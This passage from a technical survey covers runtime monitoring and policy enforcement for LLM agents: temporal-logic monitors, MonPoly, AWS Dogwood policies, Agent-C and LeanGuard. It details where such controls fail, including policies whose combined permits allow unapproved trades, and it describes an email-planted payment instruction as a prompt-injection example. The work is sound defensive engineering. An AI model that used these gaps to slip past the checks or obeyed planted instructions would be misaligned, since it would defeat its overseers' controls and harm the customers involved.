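Splitting that formula into `(¬refund W approval) ∧ F approval` lets a monitor check the part with W at every refund and leave the part with F until the run ends. Such a split always exists, because every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a *liveness property*, one that no finite prefix can refute. This is a classic theorem by Alpern and Schneider, and Amjad and colleagues give a new proof of it.

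Bauer and colleagues call a rule *monitorable* if every prefix has some finite continuation that leads to "true" or "false". Every safety or co-safety property is monitorable, and so are some other rules, such as Bollig's example `F p ∨ G r`. For the refund agent, this could mean that the agent either gets an approval at some point or does nothing except read records. The rule is monitorable because an approval at any time would make it true. But monitorability doesn't guarantee that a verdict will arrive. If the agent authenticates a customer and then reads records forever, it violates the rule while the verdict stays "undecided".

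The duty to unfreeze accounts is not monitorable in LTL3. Amjad and colleagues show this for a rule of the same form, which requires that every request eventually be acknowledged. Any prefix can continue with acknowledgements forever, which satisfies the rule, or with requests forever, which violates it. The smallest monitor for such a rule has one state and always returns "undecided".

This outcome is common. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a survey of real specifications, and 43 of the monitors had only this single state. An engineer who installed one would never see an alarm, and might assume the rule was being followed.

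For some rules, a verdict can become impossible partway through a run. Suppose an agent must either authenticate the customer at its second step or keep saving its work forever. If it authenticates the customer at that step, it satisfies the rule. If it does anything else, the verdict depends on whether it keeps saving forever, which no finite record can prove or disprove. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix after which no verdict is possible an *ugly prefix*.

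Finite-trace verdicts solve much of the problem for an agent whose runs end, but they are less useful for an assistant that stays active for months. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) shows that no monitor can give a correct verdict on a rule that allows an event only finitely many times, such as "the agent must eventually stop retrying." One solution is to add a limit. "The agent may retry at most five times in a row" is a safety property, and a monitor can detect a violation at the sixth consecutive retry. A duty to unfreeze an account also becomes a safety property if the agent must do it within twenty events.

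Another option is to act on the "for now" verdicts, but these can depend on when they are checked. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a flashing light that must be on infinitely often. The "for now" verdict changes each time the light turns on or off, even though the light is behaving correctly. The formula `G F save` has the same problem, because its verdict on a finite trace depends only on the last event.

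Aceto and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed definition of monitorability, and rank the definitions by what they guarantee. A monitor that never gives a verdict is still *sound*, because it never contradicts the rule, so they suggest that a useful monitor should at least reach a verdict on some trace. A stronger definition requires that a verdict remain possible whatever has happened so far, and a still stronger one requires the monitor to catch every violation or confirm every success. For safety rules such as the refund checkpoint, a monitor can catch every violation, which is what an organisation usually needs from a control.

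Before using a generated monitor, an engineer can check it for states from which it can reach neither "true" nor "false". This check is fast once the monitor is built, but deciding monitorability from the formula can be much harder. Bollig reports that the problem is PSPACE-hard for LTL with future operators, and the best upper bound he gives is exponential space.

### Memory and time

Once the machine exists, each event requires one look-up in its table, however long the run has been. The monitor stores only the table and the current state. A thousand agents running under the same rule can share one table, and each run adds only its current state, which takes two bits for a machine with three states.

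The table can be very large, because translating the formula into Büchi automata can increase its size exponentially, and making the automata deterministic can do so again. For a formula of length *n*, the machine can have on the order of 2^(2^*n*) states. Bauer and colleagues cite a doubly exponential lower bound by Kupferman and Vardi, so no construction can avoid this growth for every formula. A monitor can avoid the second increase by tracking the set of states the nondeterministic automata could be in, which saves memory but takes more work per event.

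Real rules seem to need much smaller monitors. For the 54 monitorable formulas in Bauer and colleagues' collection, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula. Almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total. But the formulas came from work on concurrent and reactive systems, and rules for agents may differ.

A small change in a rule can greatly change how much the monitor has to store. Suppose a refund is allowed only if there was an approval exactly ten events earlier. The monitor has to store which of the last ten events were approvals, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories. If the rule instead allows a refund when there was an approval at any point in the last ten events, the monitor only has to track how many events ago the most recent approval occurred. That leaves eleven cases, one for each of the ten possible distances and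 one for no approval in the last ten events.

Combining rules into one monitor can also require many more states. Suppose ten kinds of action each need a fresh approval of their own kind. Ten separate monitors have 30 states in total, and each event takes ten look-ups. A single monitor for all ten rules needs 1,025 states, one for each combination of approvals held and one for "violated". Separate monitors are enough here because the rules do not interact. For rules that can conflict, as in the ticket office, the combined monitor may be worth the extra states.

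For a rule in past form, the monitor can replace the table with a more compact representation that stores one bit for each temporal operator. The rule about one approval per refund needs only one bit, `held`. At each refund, the monitor reports a violation if `held` is false. After every event, it sets `held` to `approval ∨ (held ∧ ¬refund)`. The Y in the formula requires the check to come before the update. With *k* past operators inside the G, the full state machine has at most 2^*k* states, one for each combination of bits, plus the violated state. Its size is therefore at most exponential in the size of the formula, and the monitor never has to write it out.

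These computational requirements apply to rules that refer only to kinds of event. If each approval must match a particular customer, the monitor must keep a separate state for every customer with an open approval. The alternative is to use a tool such as MonPoly that handles data directly.

When an agent makes several calls at once, the trace may record two unrelated calls in either order. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (Leucker, 2025) adapts the construction to this case. The designer declares which events are independent, and swapping adjacent independent events doesn't change the monitor's verdict. For example, two record look-ups could be independent, but an approval and a refund could not.

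No fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the size of the resulting machine. Leucker also mentions the simpler approach of writing the rule in ordinary LTL and checking that it does not depend on the order of independent events. An engineer can test whether the verdicts depend on that order by checking that, from every state of the finished minimal machine, both orders of each independent pair lead to the same state.

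## Rules that compare values, times and counts

Suppose a supervisor approves a refund on order 17, and the agent then refunds order 18. The approval rules described so far accept this run because they refer to events only by name.

An author could give every order its own event names, such as `approval_17` and `refund_18`, and write a copy of the rule for each. That might work for a company's five warehouses, but new order numbers and payees keep appearing while the monitor runs. The usual solution is to let events carry values and write one rule for all of them:

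`G ∀o. (refund(o) → O approval(o))`

The symbol ∀ means "for every". Each refund now needs an approval for the same order *o*, so the refund on order 18 is a violation. A rule can also compare amounts. The formula `G ∀o. ∀a. (refund(o, a) → ∃b. (O approval(o, b) ∧ a ≤ b))`, where ∃ means "there is some", allows a refund up to the approved amount, so a $120 refund on an $80 approval is a violation.

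In their study of recorded agent runs, Kekatos and colleagues use a rule of this kind for bank transfers:

`G ∀p. (transfer(p) → O known_payee(p))`

In words, the rule is "always, for every payee *p*, a transfer to *p* requires that *p* was known before". A payee counts as known if earlier account data listed it as a sender or recipient. The paper compares two runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the first, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the supplier's account number also appears in the past transactions. In the second, an attacker has planted a payment instruction in an email, and the account number in it appears nowhere else. Only the second run violates the rule.

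`O` does not strictly mean "before", because it includes the present. If the system adds each payee to the known list in the same step as the transfer, every transfer satisfies the rule.

### Time windows

Some permissions expire. Rules can express this if each event has a timestamp and each temporal operator can have a time window. For example, `O[0,24h] consent` is true if a consent event occurred in the last 24 hours. A logic with both quantifiers and time windows is called *metric first-order temporal logic*, or MFOTL.

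Kekatos and colleagues tested three timed rules on logs they wrote themselves, because the benchmarks they studied had no timestamps. Under the first rule, a data export passes if the user consented 12 hours earlier, fails if the consent is 48 hours old, and passes again if the user has renewed it. The second rule flags a third adjustment of a device within six hours, and the third rule requires an authorization from the last eight hours. In each case, the same action can pass or fail depending on how much time has elapsed. The tests show what the logic can express, but they don't measure how well such rules work on real agents.

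One tool call can make several facts true at once, for example by opening a data channel and giving a record a new location. The medical-evacuation study by Kekatos and colleagues assigns all the facts from one call to the same point in time. If the conversion software spread them over successive steps, the apparent time between two calls would grow with the number of facts recorded between them. Checks on time windows would then give wrong results without any error message.

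Their launch rule also shows how a past-time formula can misstate a deadline. The policy requires urgent casualties to be evacuated within the hour. The formula requires only that when an aircraft takes off for an urgent casualty, the casualty event is at most an hour old. Launching after 70 minutes violates this rule, but never launching does not. A gate that enforced the formula would block a late rescue flight. Expressing the deadline requires a future operator, as in `G ∀m. (urgent_casualty(m) → F[0,1h] launch(m))`, and a monitor can report a violation once the hour has passed without a launch.

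### Tables instead of states

A finite-state machine cannot check the payee rule, because there is no limit on how many payees the monitor may have to store. MonPoly, a monitor for MFOTL, stores tables of values instead. Its input is a formula that describes the violation, `transfer(p) ∧ ¬O known_payee(p)`, and it reports every *p* that satisfies the formula, so the alarm identifies the payee.

The table below follows a monitor for the violation `refund(o) ∧ ¬O[0,24h] approval(o)`, a refund on an order with no approval in the last 24 hours.

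| Time | Event | Approvals stored afterwards | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | `approval(17)` | 17 (Monday 09:00) | |
| Monday 10:00 | `refund(18)` | 17 (Monday 09:00) | Order 18 |
| Monday 15:00 | `approval(18)` | 17 (Monday 09:00), 18 (Monday 15:00) | |
| Tuesday 11:00 | `refund(18)` | 18 (Monday 15:00) | |
| Tuesday 12:00 | `refund(17)` | 18 (Monday 15:00) | Order 17 |

The monitor can delete the approval for order 17 on Tuesday morning, when the approval is more than 24 hours old. It needs to keep only the latest approval for each order, so a renewed approval replaces the old one. If the rule also required an approval to be at least ten minutes old, the monitor might have to keep several approval times for one order, because the latest approval could be too recent while an earlier one was still valid. The payee rule has no time window, so its table grows with every new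 payee.

The same scheme handles single-use approvals. An approval adds a row for its order and a refund deletes that row, which is equivalent to keeping one `held` bit per order.

MonPoly's tables must stay finite, which restricts the formulas it accepts. On its own, `¬O known_payee(p)` is true of every account number that has never come up, so its answers cannot fit in a finite table. In the full violation formula, `transfer(p)` supplies a finite list of candidates, and the monitor only has to remove the known ones. Formulas that limit their answers in this way belong to the *safe-range* fragment. MonPoly also needs an upper limit on every future window, such as the one-hour deadline for the launch. Formulas that meet both conditions form the *monitorable fragment* of MFOTL. "Monitorable" has a different meaning in LTL3, where it describes a rule that can still reach a verdict after any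 prefix.

VeriMon and DejaVu can check many of the same rules. According to Kekatos and colleagues' study of recorded runs, VeriMon is MonPoly's formally verified kernel and covers the same fragment, so it is the natural choice for an organization that needs a machine-checked monitor. The proof covers only the monitoring algorithm, so the rule can still be wrong. DejaVu handles first-order rules about the past but needs an extension for time windows. It stores sets of values as *binary decision diagrams*, compact graphs that represent yes-or-no functions of bits. Kekatos and colleagues ran all three tools on the untimed rules over 483 recorded attack chains, and each tool flagged the same chains.

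### Dogwood

In August 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released Dogwood, an open-source language for policies on agent actions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* reports that Dogwood's temporal operators are shorthand for formulas in a subset of MFOTL.

Dogwood extends Cedar, an earlier AWS language for access control. A Cedar policy is a `permit` or `forbid` rule about a *principal* (whoever makes the request), an action and a resource. Cedar denies a request unless some `permit` applies, and a `forbid` that applies overrides every `permit`. Cedar evaluates only the current request, so a Cedar policy is a single-action filter. Dogwood adds a `when temporal` clause for conditions on earlier events. Dogwood's interpreter checks these conditions against the history and passes the result to Cedar as an extra field of the request. Every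 valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy.

Developers can use Dogwood in AgentCore, the AWS platform for running agents. A gateway intercepts each of the agent's tool calls and checks it against the policies (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The history covers one *session*, a group of calls that share an identifier.

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes three kinds of event for each action:

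- a `request`, for each authorized call, with its inputs;
- a `response`, when the tool returns successfully, with its inputs and outputs;
- an `error`, when a policy denies the call or the tool fails.

A policy can combine these events with four main operators.

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `formerly within 1h e` | *e* occurred in the last hour |
| `p since within 1h e` | *e* occurred in the last hour, and *p* has been true ever since |
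| `count` | The number of matching events in the window |
| `sum` | The total of a numerical input over the matching events in the window |

The first two correspond to `O` and `S` with a window. The other two can enforce limits such as $250 a day on purchases.

### Three policies from the documentation

AWS's examples use an agent that can look up an account balance, read the transaction history and transfer funds. The first policy permits a transfer only to an account that the agent has looked up. Without the long resource names, its condition is:

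`formerly within 1h get_account_balance::response{output.accountId: context.input.toAccount}`

The field before the colon comes from the recorded lookup, the field after it comes from the pending transfer, and the two must be equal. This is the payee rule with a one-hour window.

| Requests in the session | Decision on the transfer |
|---|---|
| Transfer with no earlier lookup | Deny |
| Look up an account, then transfer to it | Allow |
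| Look up one account, then transfer to another | Deny |

The lookup needs its own `permit`. Without one, the engine denies the lookup and records an `error` instead of a `response`, so the condition for the transfer is never true. The policy stops an agent from paying into an account number it made up. But the agent chooses which customer to look up, so it can still look up the wrong customer and pay them.

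The second policy makes each approval valid for one transfer, with the balance lookup standing in for the approval:

`!transfer_funds::response since within 1h get_account_balance::response`

| Requests in the session | Decision on the last transfer |
|---|---|
| Approval, transfer | Allow |
| Approval, transfer, transfer | Deny |
| Approval, transfer, approval, transfer | Allow |

This condition does not compare any values, so an approval for one account also covers a transfer to another, as with orders 17 and 18. The share sale example in AWS's *Temporal policies* is a better model. In it, the approval must name the same stock and number of shares as the sale, and its output must include `approved: true`. Checking the output is necessary because an approval tool can run successfully and still return a refusal.

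The third example requires three steps in order: a balance lookup, a reading of the history, and a transfer. One policy permits reading the history if a balance lookup finished in the last five minutes. Another permits a transfer if a reading of the history finished in the last five minutes.

| Requests in the session | Decision |
|---|---|
| History or transfer before any balance lookup | Deny |
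| Balance, history, transfer | Allow each step |

Each link has its own time window. If the agent looks up the balance at 12:00, reads the history at 12:04 and makes the transfer at 12:08, every step falls within its window, but the balance is eight minutes old by the time of the transfer. An author who wants all three steps within five minutes has to add a condition on the balance lookup to the second policy.

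### How permits combine

A request needs only one `permit`, so adding permits can never make a set of policies stricter. An engine containing all three examples would allow a transfer that met any one of their conditions. The single-use policy would not stop a second transfer on the same approval, because the first policy permits it if the agent has looked up the recipient in the last hour. To require every condition, the author can join them with `&&` in one `permit`, or write one plain `permit` and a separate `forbid … unless` for each condition.

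AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) makes this mistake. It sets out seven controls for a hypothetical private bank and writes several of them as separate permits for the same trading tool. One permits a trade if the agent fetched a market price in the last 30 seconds. Another is supposed to require an advisor's approval for large trades. Together, they allow a $30,000 trade without approval if the agent has just fetched a price.

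Other policies in the post are wrong even on their own. The $60,000 cap on trades adds up a field from price lookups instead of trades, so trades never count towards it. Another policy is supposed to remove the agent's trading rights when the advisor has been away for 15 minutes, but it uses `unless` where it needs `when`, so it grants those rights only after the advisor has been away that long. Under the approval policy, any completed trade uses up the approval, even a small trade that needed none, so an agent that makes a $15,000 trade after the approval can no longer make the $30,000 trade the advisor approved.

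The post gives a decision table for each policy, and running the policies against those tables would have revealed the errors in the cap and the trading rights. AgentCore's log-only mode, which records what a policy would decide without enforcing it, suits such tests. The permits need to be tested together, because each one may give the right answers alone.

### Matching a request or a response

When the engine decides on a call, the history already contains that call's `request` but not its `response`. This matters when a rule refers to the action it controls. AWS gives the example of a cool-down that forbids a transfer within a minute of the last one. The rule works if it matches responses, but if it matches requests, it also matches the pending transfer's own request and blocks every transfer.

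The table applies the same reasoning to other rules, assuming that each transfer finishes before the next one starts.

| Rule on transfers | If it matches `request` | If it matches `response` |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid within a minute of the last one | Blocks every transfer | Works as intended |
| One per approval | Blocks every transfer | Works as intended |
| Forbid if `count` in five minutes is over 3 | Blocks the fourth | Allows the fourth and blocks the fifth |
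| Forbid if `sum` in five minutes is at least $3,000 | Includes the pending amount | Ignores the pending amount, so a first transfer of $10,000 passes |

In the single-use rule, matching the response has the same effect as `Y` in the temporal-logic formula, which moved the check to the position before the refund. Limits on counts and totals usually need to match requests instead, so that they include the pending call. Matching requests is also safer when calls overlap. InfoQ describes an example from AWS in which an agent starts three $2,000 transfers before any has finished. A $5,000 cap allows all three if the total is calculated from responses, but stops the third if it is calculated from requests.

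If the rule refers to a different action, which event to use depends on what the rule is meant to require. A `request` shows only that the agent made an authorized call, whereas a `response` shows that the tool succeeded. An `error` event records both denials by the engine and tool failures. AWS uses it to forbid transfers for three minutes after the engine denies a balance lookup, but a lookup that times out would block transfers too.

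### Limits

According to its documentation, AWS allows at most 25 temporal policies per engine, three temporal operators per policy and 24 hours for any window. The 24-hour limit is safe for a rule that requires approval before a transfer, because the approval expires and the agent has to get a new one. But if a rule forbids sending data after the user revokes access, the ban also expires, and the agent may start sending again in a session that lasts more than a day.

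Windows also count back from the current request, so they do not follow calendar days. Suppose the spending limit is $250 a day, and an agent spends $200 at 23:00 and tries to spend another $200 at 01:00. Each purchase is within the limit for its date, but a 24-hour window would block the second. InfoQ reports that AWS plans to add windows tied to clock time.

Policies with temporal conditions also lose the automated analysis available for Cedar, which can determine whether one set of policies allows a request that another denies. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) cites this kind of comparison and the prospect of temporal policies as reasons for adopting Cedar in NVIDIA's sandbox software for agents. According to InfoQ, AWS made Dogwood a separate language because Cedar's analysis tools do not work on Dogwood's temporal conditions. An analyzer for temporal policies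 could have checked whether the bank's agent can ever make a large trade without approval. For now, policy writers have to rely on tests, which cover only the sequences they think of.

Checking a Dogwood condition can also take longer as the event log grows, whereas a finite-state monitor needs one table look-up per event. AWS released the original interpreter for experiments and testing, and advised against using it for authorization in production. It has since introduced a local Dogwood engine and Strands Box, which it describes as a sandbox powered by the language. Zorz (2026) reports in *Strands Box* that the sandbox checks what an agent has already done before letting it run commands, run code or call an API.

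Dogwood policies cannot yet require an agent to act eventually, for example to unfreeze every account it freezes, but this is on the roadmap. A policy can forbid refunds while an account is frozen, using a condition such as `!unfreeze::response since within 24h freeze::response`. This gives an agent that needs to issue a refund a reason to unfreeze the account first. But if the agent ends the run instead, the account stays frozen and no policy has denied anything.

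## Translating a written policy into formal rules

Most organisations already have policies written in prose for staff who can work out what the author meant, but a monitor needs a rule that specifies every detail. A typical sentence in the retail policy of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, requires the agent to confirm the customer's user ID, by email or by name and zip code, before it proceeds with any task. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turn this sentence into a rule for Agent-C, their system for checking tool calls before they run.

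### Decisions behind one sentence

Read literally, "any task" covers every tool call, including the lookup that confirms the customer's identity, so the agent could never make its first call. The formal rule must exempt the lookup, and perhaps also the tool that transfers a customer to a human, since a customer the agent cannot identify may need it.

The author also has to decide whether a failed lookup counts. If a customer gives an unknown email address, the lookup still runs and returns an error. A rule that requires only an earlier lookup would then let the agent open any order.

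A successful lookup may still concern the wrong person. In one of Kamath and colleagues' tests, a simulated customer identified herself correctly and then asked to return a laptop from someone else's order. The agent, which ran under a different rule system called AgentSpec, tried to open that order.

Finally, the sentence sets no time limit. This hardly matters in a ten-minute chat, but if the session stays open all day, somebody else may be typing by the afternoon.

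Agent-C's rule for opening an order is roughly this, where `lookup(u)` is an email lookup that returned *u*:

`G ∀o. (get_order_details(o) → ∃u. (O lookup(u) ∧ u ≠ "user not found" ∧ owner(o) = u ∧ exists(o)))`

The table compares it with an identity rule for a bank's agent from AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

| Decision | Agent-C's order rule | AWS's bank rule |
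|---|---|---|
| Which calls need confirmation? | Opening an order (other tools have their own rules) | Transferring money |
| Does a failed check count? | No, the output must differ from the error message | No, the output must include `verified: true` |
| Must it be the same customer? | Yes, the lookup must return the order's owner | Yes, both calls must name the same account |
| When does it expire? | Never during the run | After 15 minutes |

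The agent has not opened the order yet, so the trace does not contain the order's owner. Agent-C therefore looks up the owner in the shop's database through read-only functions that the tools' developers supply.

The two rules also treat failures differently. AWS's rule requires a sign of success, while Agent-C's only excludes one specific error message. A lookup that timed out with a different message would therefore pass that part of Agent-C's check. The ownership condition would still catch it, because an error message can't be a valid owner, but a rule without that condition could accept the failed lookup.

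The order rule above accepts only email lookups. For `get_user_details`, which opens a customer's profile, Kamath and colleagues join an email rule and a name-and-zip rule with "or". Each rule covers every profile the agent opens in the run. If the agent opens two customers' profiles after identifying one by email and the other by name and zip, neither rule holds for the whole run, and the verdict is a violation. If it identifies both by email, the run passes. The two runs should get the same verdict, because the retail policy allows only one customer per conversation. Moving the "or" inside the rule, so that each profile needs one lookup or the other, would make the verdicts match. A separate rule could limit the conversation to one customer.

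### Experts writing rules directly

Elkoussy and Perez avoid translation from English by having people write AgentLTL rules directly in terms of the tools' names and typed arguments. The rule writer uses `get_order_details` instead of "task", so no program has to guess which events the English word refers to. Matching phrases to events is called *grounding*, and Elkoussy and Perez cite VLTL-Bench, a benchmark for translating English into LTL, as evidence that it remains a problem. The rule writer still has to make every decision in the table.

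Their experiments do not measure how often people get those decisions wrong, because a program generated the test rules from a reference run of each task, without a written policy. The closest figures for hand-written rules come from Greenman and colleagues, who found errors in 21% to 34% of their participants' formulas for finite traces.

Templates leave less to write because they already include the code for the check. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) starts from sentences such as "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]" and fills in a transfer tool, its amount argument and a $500 limit. All the violations in its test set can be detected from a single call and the current state, but the DECLARE templates could serve the same purpose for rules about order.

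### Drafts from a language model

Kamath and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write Agent-C rules from the retail policy. The prompt included tool descriptions, a worked example, and a list of 11 functions for querying the shop's database, so people had already done part of the translation. A small model, Qwen3-8B, then handled ordinary retail tasks under the drafted rules. It followed the policy in every task and completed 42.11% of them, the same results as with the hand-written rules.

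Equal results do not show that the two sets of rules are equivalent. The customers in these tasks were not trying to get around the policy, so a missing condition might never have mattered. The test also does not measure how many drafted rules were wrong.

The drafted rule for `get_user_details` contains a condition that checks almost nothing. It joins six parts with "or", each requiring the agent to open the customer's profile before using a different tool that changes an order. A part is true if the agent never uses its tool, so the whole condition fails only in a run that uses all six tools, each at least once before successfully opening the profile. Kamath and colleagues consider the drafted rule correct and note that rules for other tools cover its extra checks, so the weak condition may do no harm there, but it would matter if a rule author relied on it.

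Kang and colleagues measured what can be lost when a policy is translated into checklists rather than formal rules. A language model turned the airline policy into a checklist for each tool, and a second model used the checklist to judge calls. In tasks that required a change to the booking system, agents succeeded in 44.2% of trials when the second model also had the original policy, and in 28.8% when it had only the checklist. Without the policy text, the block rate rose from 44.1% to 60.1%. They explain that the text helped the model recognise which items did not apply. The checklist-only version also had to block a call if any item was unmet, so the missing text may not account for the whole difference.

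AWS's drafting tool for Dogwood works in four steps:

1. It splits the document into separate rules about particular tools.
2. It sets aside rules that Dogwood cannot express.
3. It translates the rest, using a list of the tools' names, arguments and return values.
4. It checks each draft with Dogwood's compiler and retranslates rejected drafts, for a limited number of rounds.

The compiler can catch a misspelt tool name but not a valid rule with the wrong meaning. The tool therefore returns each policy with its source sentence so a person can compare the two. AWS's post gives no accuracy figures.

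One example is a rule that blocks a transfer if the total over the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000. The wording doesn't specify whether blocked attempts count toward the total. If they do, a single mistyped request for $60,000 stops every transfer for the next 12 hours. AWS counts attempts because it considers this safer for a cap. It says that a `request` event covers even denied calls, but its documentation describes a `request` as an event for an authorised call. An author who uses this rule should test whether a denied transfer counts toward the total.

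A policy for human staff may also leave out permissions that everyone takes for granted. The post's six example policies include permits for refunds and transfers but none for the identity check, so an engine with only these six would deny every identity check and therefore every transfer.

### Policies compiled in a proof assistant

LeanGuard, the policy checker that Sankar and colleagues built, uses Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant. A language model drafts the rules from the written policy, people review and correct them, and Lean compiles them into the program that checks each tool call. The retail, airline and telecom policies in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, became 45 rules covering 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean.

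For the identity sentence, LeanGuard's retail rules require the customer to be authenticated and to own the order. If the data for a check is missing or malformed, LeanGuard denies the call instead of treating the condition as false. This avoids the problem with negative checks, which can pass a lookup just because its output is not the expected error message.

Sankar and colleagues prove that LeanGuard allows a call only if the call and its history satisfy the policy's meaning in temporal logic. The proof covers every possible history, and Lean checks it once, when it builds the policy. But the proof starts from the Lean rules, so it cannot show whether those rules translate the written policy correctly.

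The limit on changes to an order shows how translating a policy can affect which calls are stopped. The τ-bench retail policy lets the agent call the exchange and modify tools "only once", which could mean once per order, once per conversation or once per tool. LeanGuard allows one modification per order. Sankar and colleagues classify this rule as stricter than the τ²-bench policy, and 158 of the calls that LeanGuard stopped had broken LeanGuard's rule.

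No call that the Lean rules deny was executed in the experiments, but LeanGuard is designed to block such calls, so this result is not evidence that the translation is accurate. Separately, a language-model judge compared the executed calls with the original prose policy. It flagged 88 of the 1,349 episodes in which the agent ran under LeanGuard and received an explanation of each denial. LeanGuard had allowed every call executed in the flagged episodes.

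### What the compiled rules leave out

The 88 episodes contain 97 flagged calls. Sankar and colleagues sorted them by the judge's objection.

| Judge's objection | Calls | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| No valid consent, although LeanGuard had a matching confirmation | 38 | Judge error or faulty confirmation record |
| Objection contradicted by facts the judge did not have | 22 | Judge error |
| Wrong order of handling the customer's requests | 14 | Judge error |
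| Improper transfer to a human | 11 | Missing rule |
| No consent for an action that LeanGuard lets the agent take without it | 7 | Possible missing rule |
| Objection to a call that only reads data | 3 | Unclear |
| Other matters without a Lean rule | 2 | Possible missing rule |

In 18 of the 22 calls, the agent switched on roaming for a phone line. LeanGuard allowed these 18 because the simulator had recorded that the line was abroad, but the judge did not take this into account.

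Neither LeanGuard nor the written policy has a rule about the order in which an agent handles a customer's requests, so these 14 objections are judge errors.

The 38 disputes over consent are harder to assign. In the experiments, a separate model turned the conversation into confirmation records, and some of those records were wrong. One record of an approval left out the customer's payment limit. In such cases, the Lean rule worked as written, but its input was false.

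That leaves about 20 calls that may point to missing rules. The figure is approximate because Sankar and colleagues sorted the calls by the type of action and whether a Lean rule covered it. In their audit, they found requirements missing from the Lean policy, including limits on the total mobile data a customer can add and a duty to collect all the items before an exchange. The audit covered only episodes that the judge had flagged, so it cannot show how many violations both the rules and the judge missed.

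Conditions about what was said in the conversation are particularly hard to formalise. PCAS, a policy checker that uses the logic language Datalog, can read messages as well as tool calls. But according to Kang and colleagues, its airline policy uses keywords to check, for example, whether the customer agreed, which can fail when the customer uses different words.

AWS's tool sets aside four kinds of rule:

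- general duties, such as exercising sound professional judgement;
- instructions to change data, such as redacting a Social Security number, because Dogwood can only allow or deny a call;
- conditions the language cannot express, such as a ban on wire transfers at weekends;
- limits that span several sessions.

It returns these rules in a separate list, so the organisation knows which parts of its policy need another control.

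### Testing a rule before use

An author can start with a few short traces whose verdicts are obvious. Each trace below tests one decision behind the identity rule.

| Trace | Expected verdict |
|---|---|
| Email lookup returns Ana, open Ana's order | Compliant |
| Open Ana's order, email lookup returns Ana | Violation |
| Email lookup fails, open Ana's order | Violation |
| Email lookup returns Ben, open Ana's order | Violation |
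| Name-and-zip lookup returns Ana, open Ana's order | Compliant |

The second trace swaps the two events of the first, so the verdict should change. If it does not, the rule is not enforcing the order. The first trace should contain only one lookup, because an earlier lookup would make the swapped trace compliant too. Swapping two events whose order does not matter, such as opening two of Ana's orders after the lookup, should not change the verdict. The last trace would show that the order rule above accepts only email.

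Swapping the order of two actions also shows that the condition in the drafted rule for `get_user_details` is weak. The condition is true if the agent opens the profile and then cancels an order, but it is also true if the agent cancels first, because the run uses none of the other five tools.

Testing on real traffic can reveal cases that the author did not think of. AWS offers a log-only mode for this, which can apply to the whole engine or to a single policy while the others stay in force. The number of logged denials can overstate how often a sequence rule would block an agent. If an agent opens five orders without a lookup, the log shows five denials, but under enforcement the first denial might have led the agent to do the lookup.

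A rule with no denials may never have applied, so the developer should also count how often it did. If it never applied because the action is rare, a hand-made violation can show whether the rule works. In LeanGuard's τ²-bench runs, the retail rule that requires the agent to read an order's status before changing it stopped only one call. That number alone does not show whether agents nearly always read the status first or seldom tried to change an order.

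Log-only runs on harmless tasks can also reveal rules that block too much. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents that also includes harmless tasks. In the medical part, their policy denied patient registration in every harmless task, so most later calls failed because the patient did not exist. The agents' success rate on those tasks fell from 45.9% to 0.3%.

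## Comparing a run with a model of the intended process

Companies often describe a procedure as a complete sequence of steps, usually in a flowchart. For the refund agent, the sequence might be to authenticate the customer, read the record, get an approval and issue the refund. In process mining, comparing recorded runs with such a sequence is called *conformance checking*.

*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes the two inputs to conformance checking. An *event log* is a collection of traces, one for each *case*, such as an order or a customer conversation. A *process model* specifies the sequences of actions the organisation allows. Conformance checking reports where each trace departs from the model, usually with a score called *fitness*, which is 1 for a perfect match and lower otherwise.

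Every event needs a case identifier, an activity name and a timestamp. *Federated Conformance Checking* (Rafiei, Pourbafrani and van der Aalst, 2025) gives an example log with three purchase orders. Its model allows the goods and the invoice to arrive in either order, but payment must come after both. The third case contains all five expected events but violates the model, because the manufacturer pays at 17:00 and receives the goods at 17:30.

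Agent records need some preparation before process mining can use them, because platforms for debugging agents show individual runs but don't sort the steps into standard activities. In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) convert user messages, model calls, tool calls and handovers between agents into events in XES, the standard format for event logs, and treat each whole conversation as one case. Existing process-mining tools can read the resulting logs without changes. They tried this on 371 runs of a simulated coffee shop, where four agents took orders, managed stock, made drinks and handled refunds.

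### Rule checking and token replay

The simplest technique derives rules from the model and tests each run against them. If the refund agent must perform each of its four steps exactly once and in order, there are four count rules and three order rules, one for each pair of neighbouring steps. A run that skips the approval breaks two of the seven, because it contains no approval and its refund has no approval before it. Its score is 1 − 2/7 ≈ 0.71. If the analyst also writes order rules for steps that are not neighbours, there are ten rules, the same run still breaks two, and its score rises to 0.8.

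*Token replay* runs the trace through a *Petri net*, a diagram of circles called *places* and boxes called *transitions*, connected by arrows. Each transition usually represents an activity, and the positions of *tokens* in the places represent the current state of the process. A transition can fire if every place with an arrow into it holds a token. Firing removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place the transition's arrows lead to. In the purchasing model, sending the order adds tokens to two places, one for the goods and one for the invoice. Payment requires a token from each branch.

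The refund agent's net is a line of five places, p0 to p4, with the four activities between them. Replay starts with a token in p0 and should end with one in p4. The table shows the run that skips the approval.

| Event | Removes a token from | Adds a token to | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | p0 | |
| `authenticate` | p0 | p1 | |
| `read_record` | p1 | p2 | |
| `refund` | p3 | p4 | p3 is empty, so the replay has to insert a token |
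| (end) | p4 | | One token is left in p2 |

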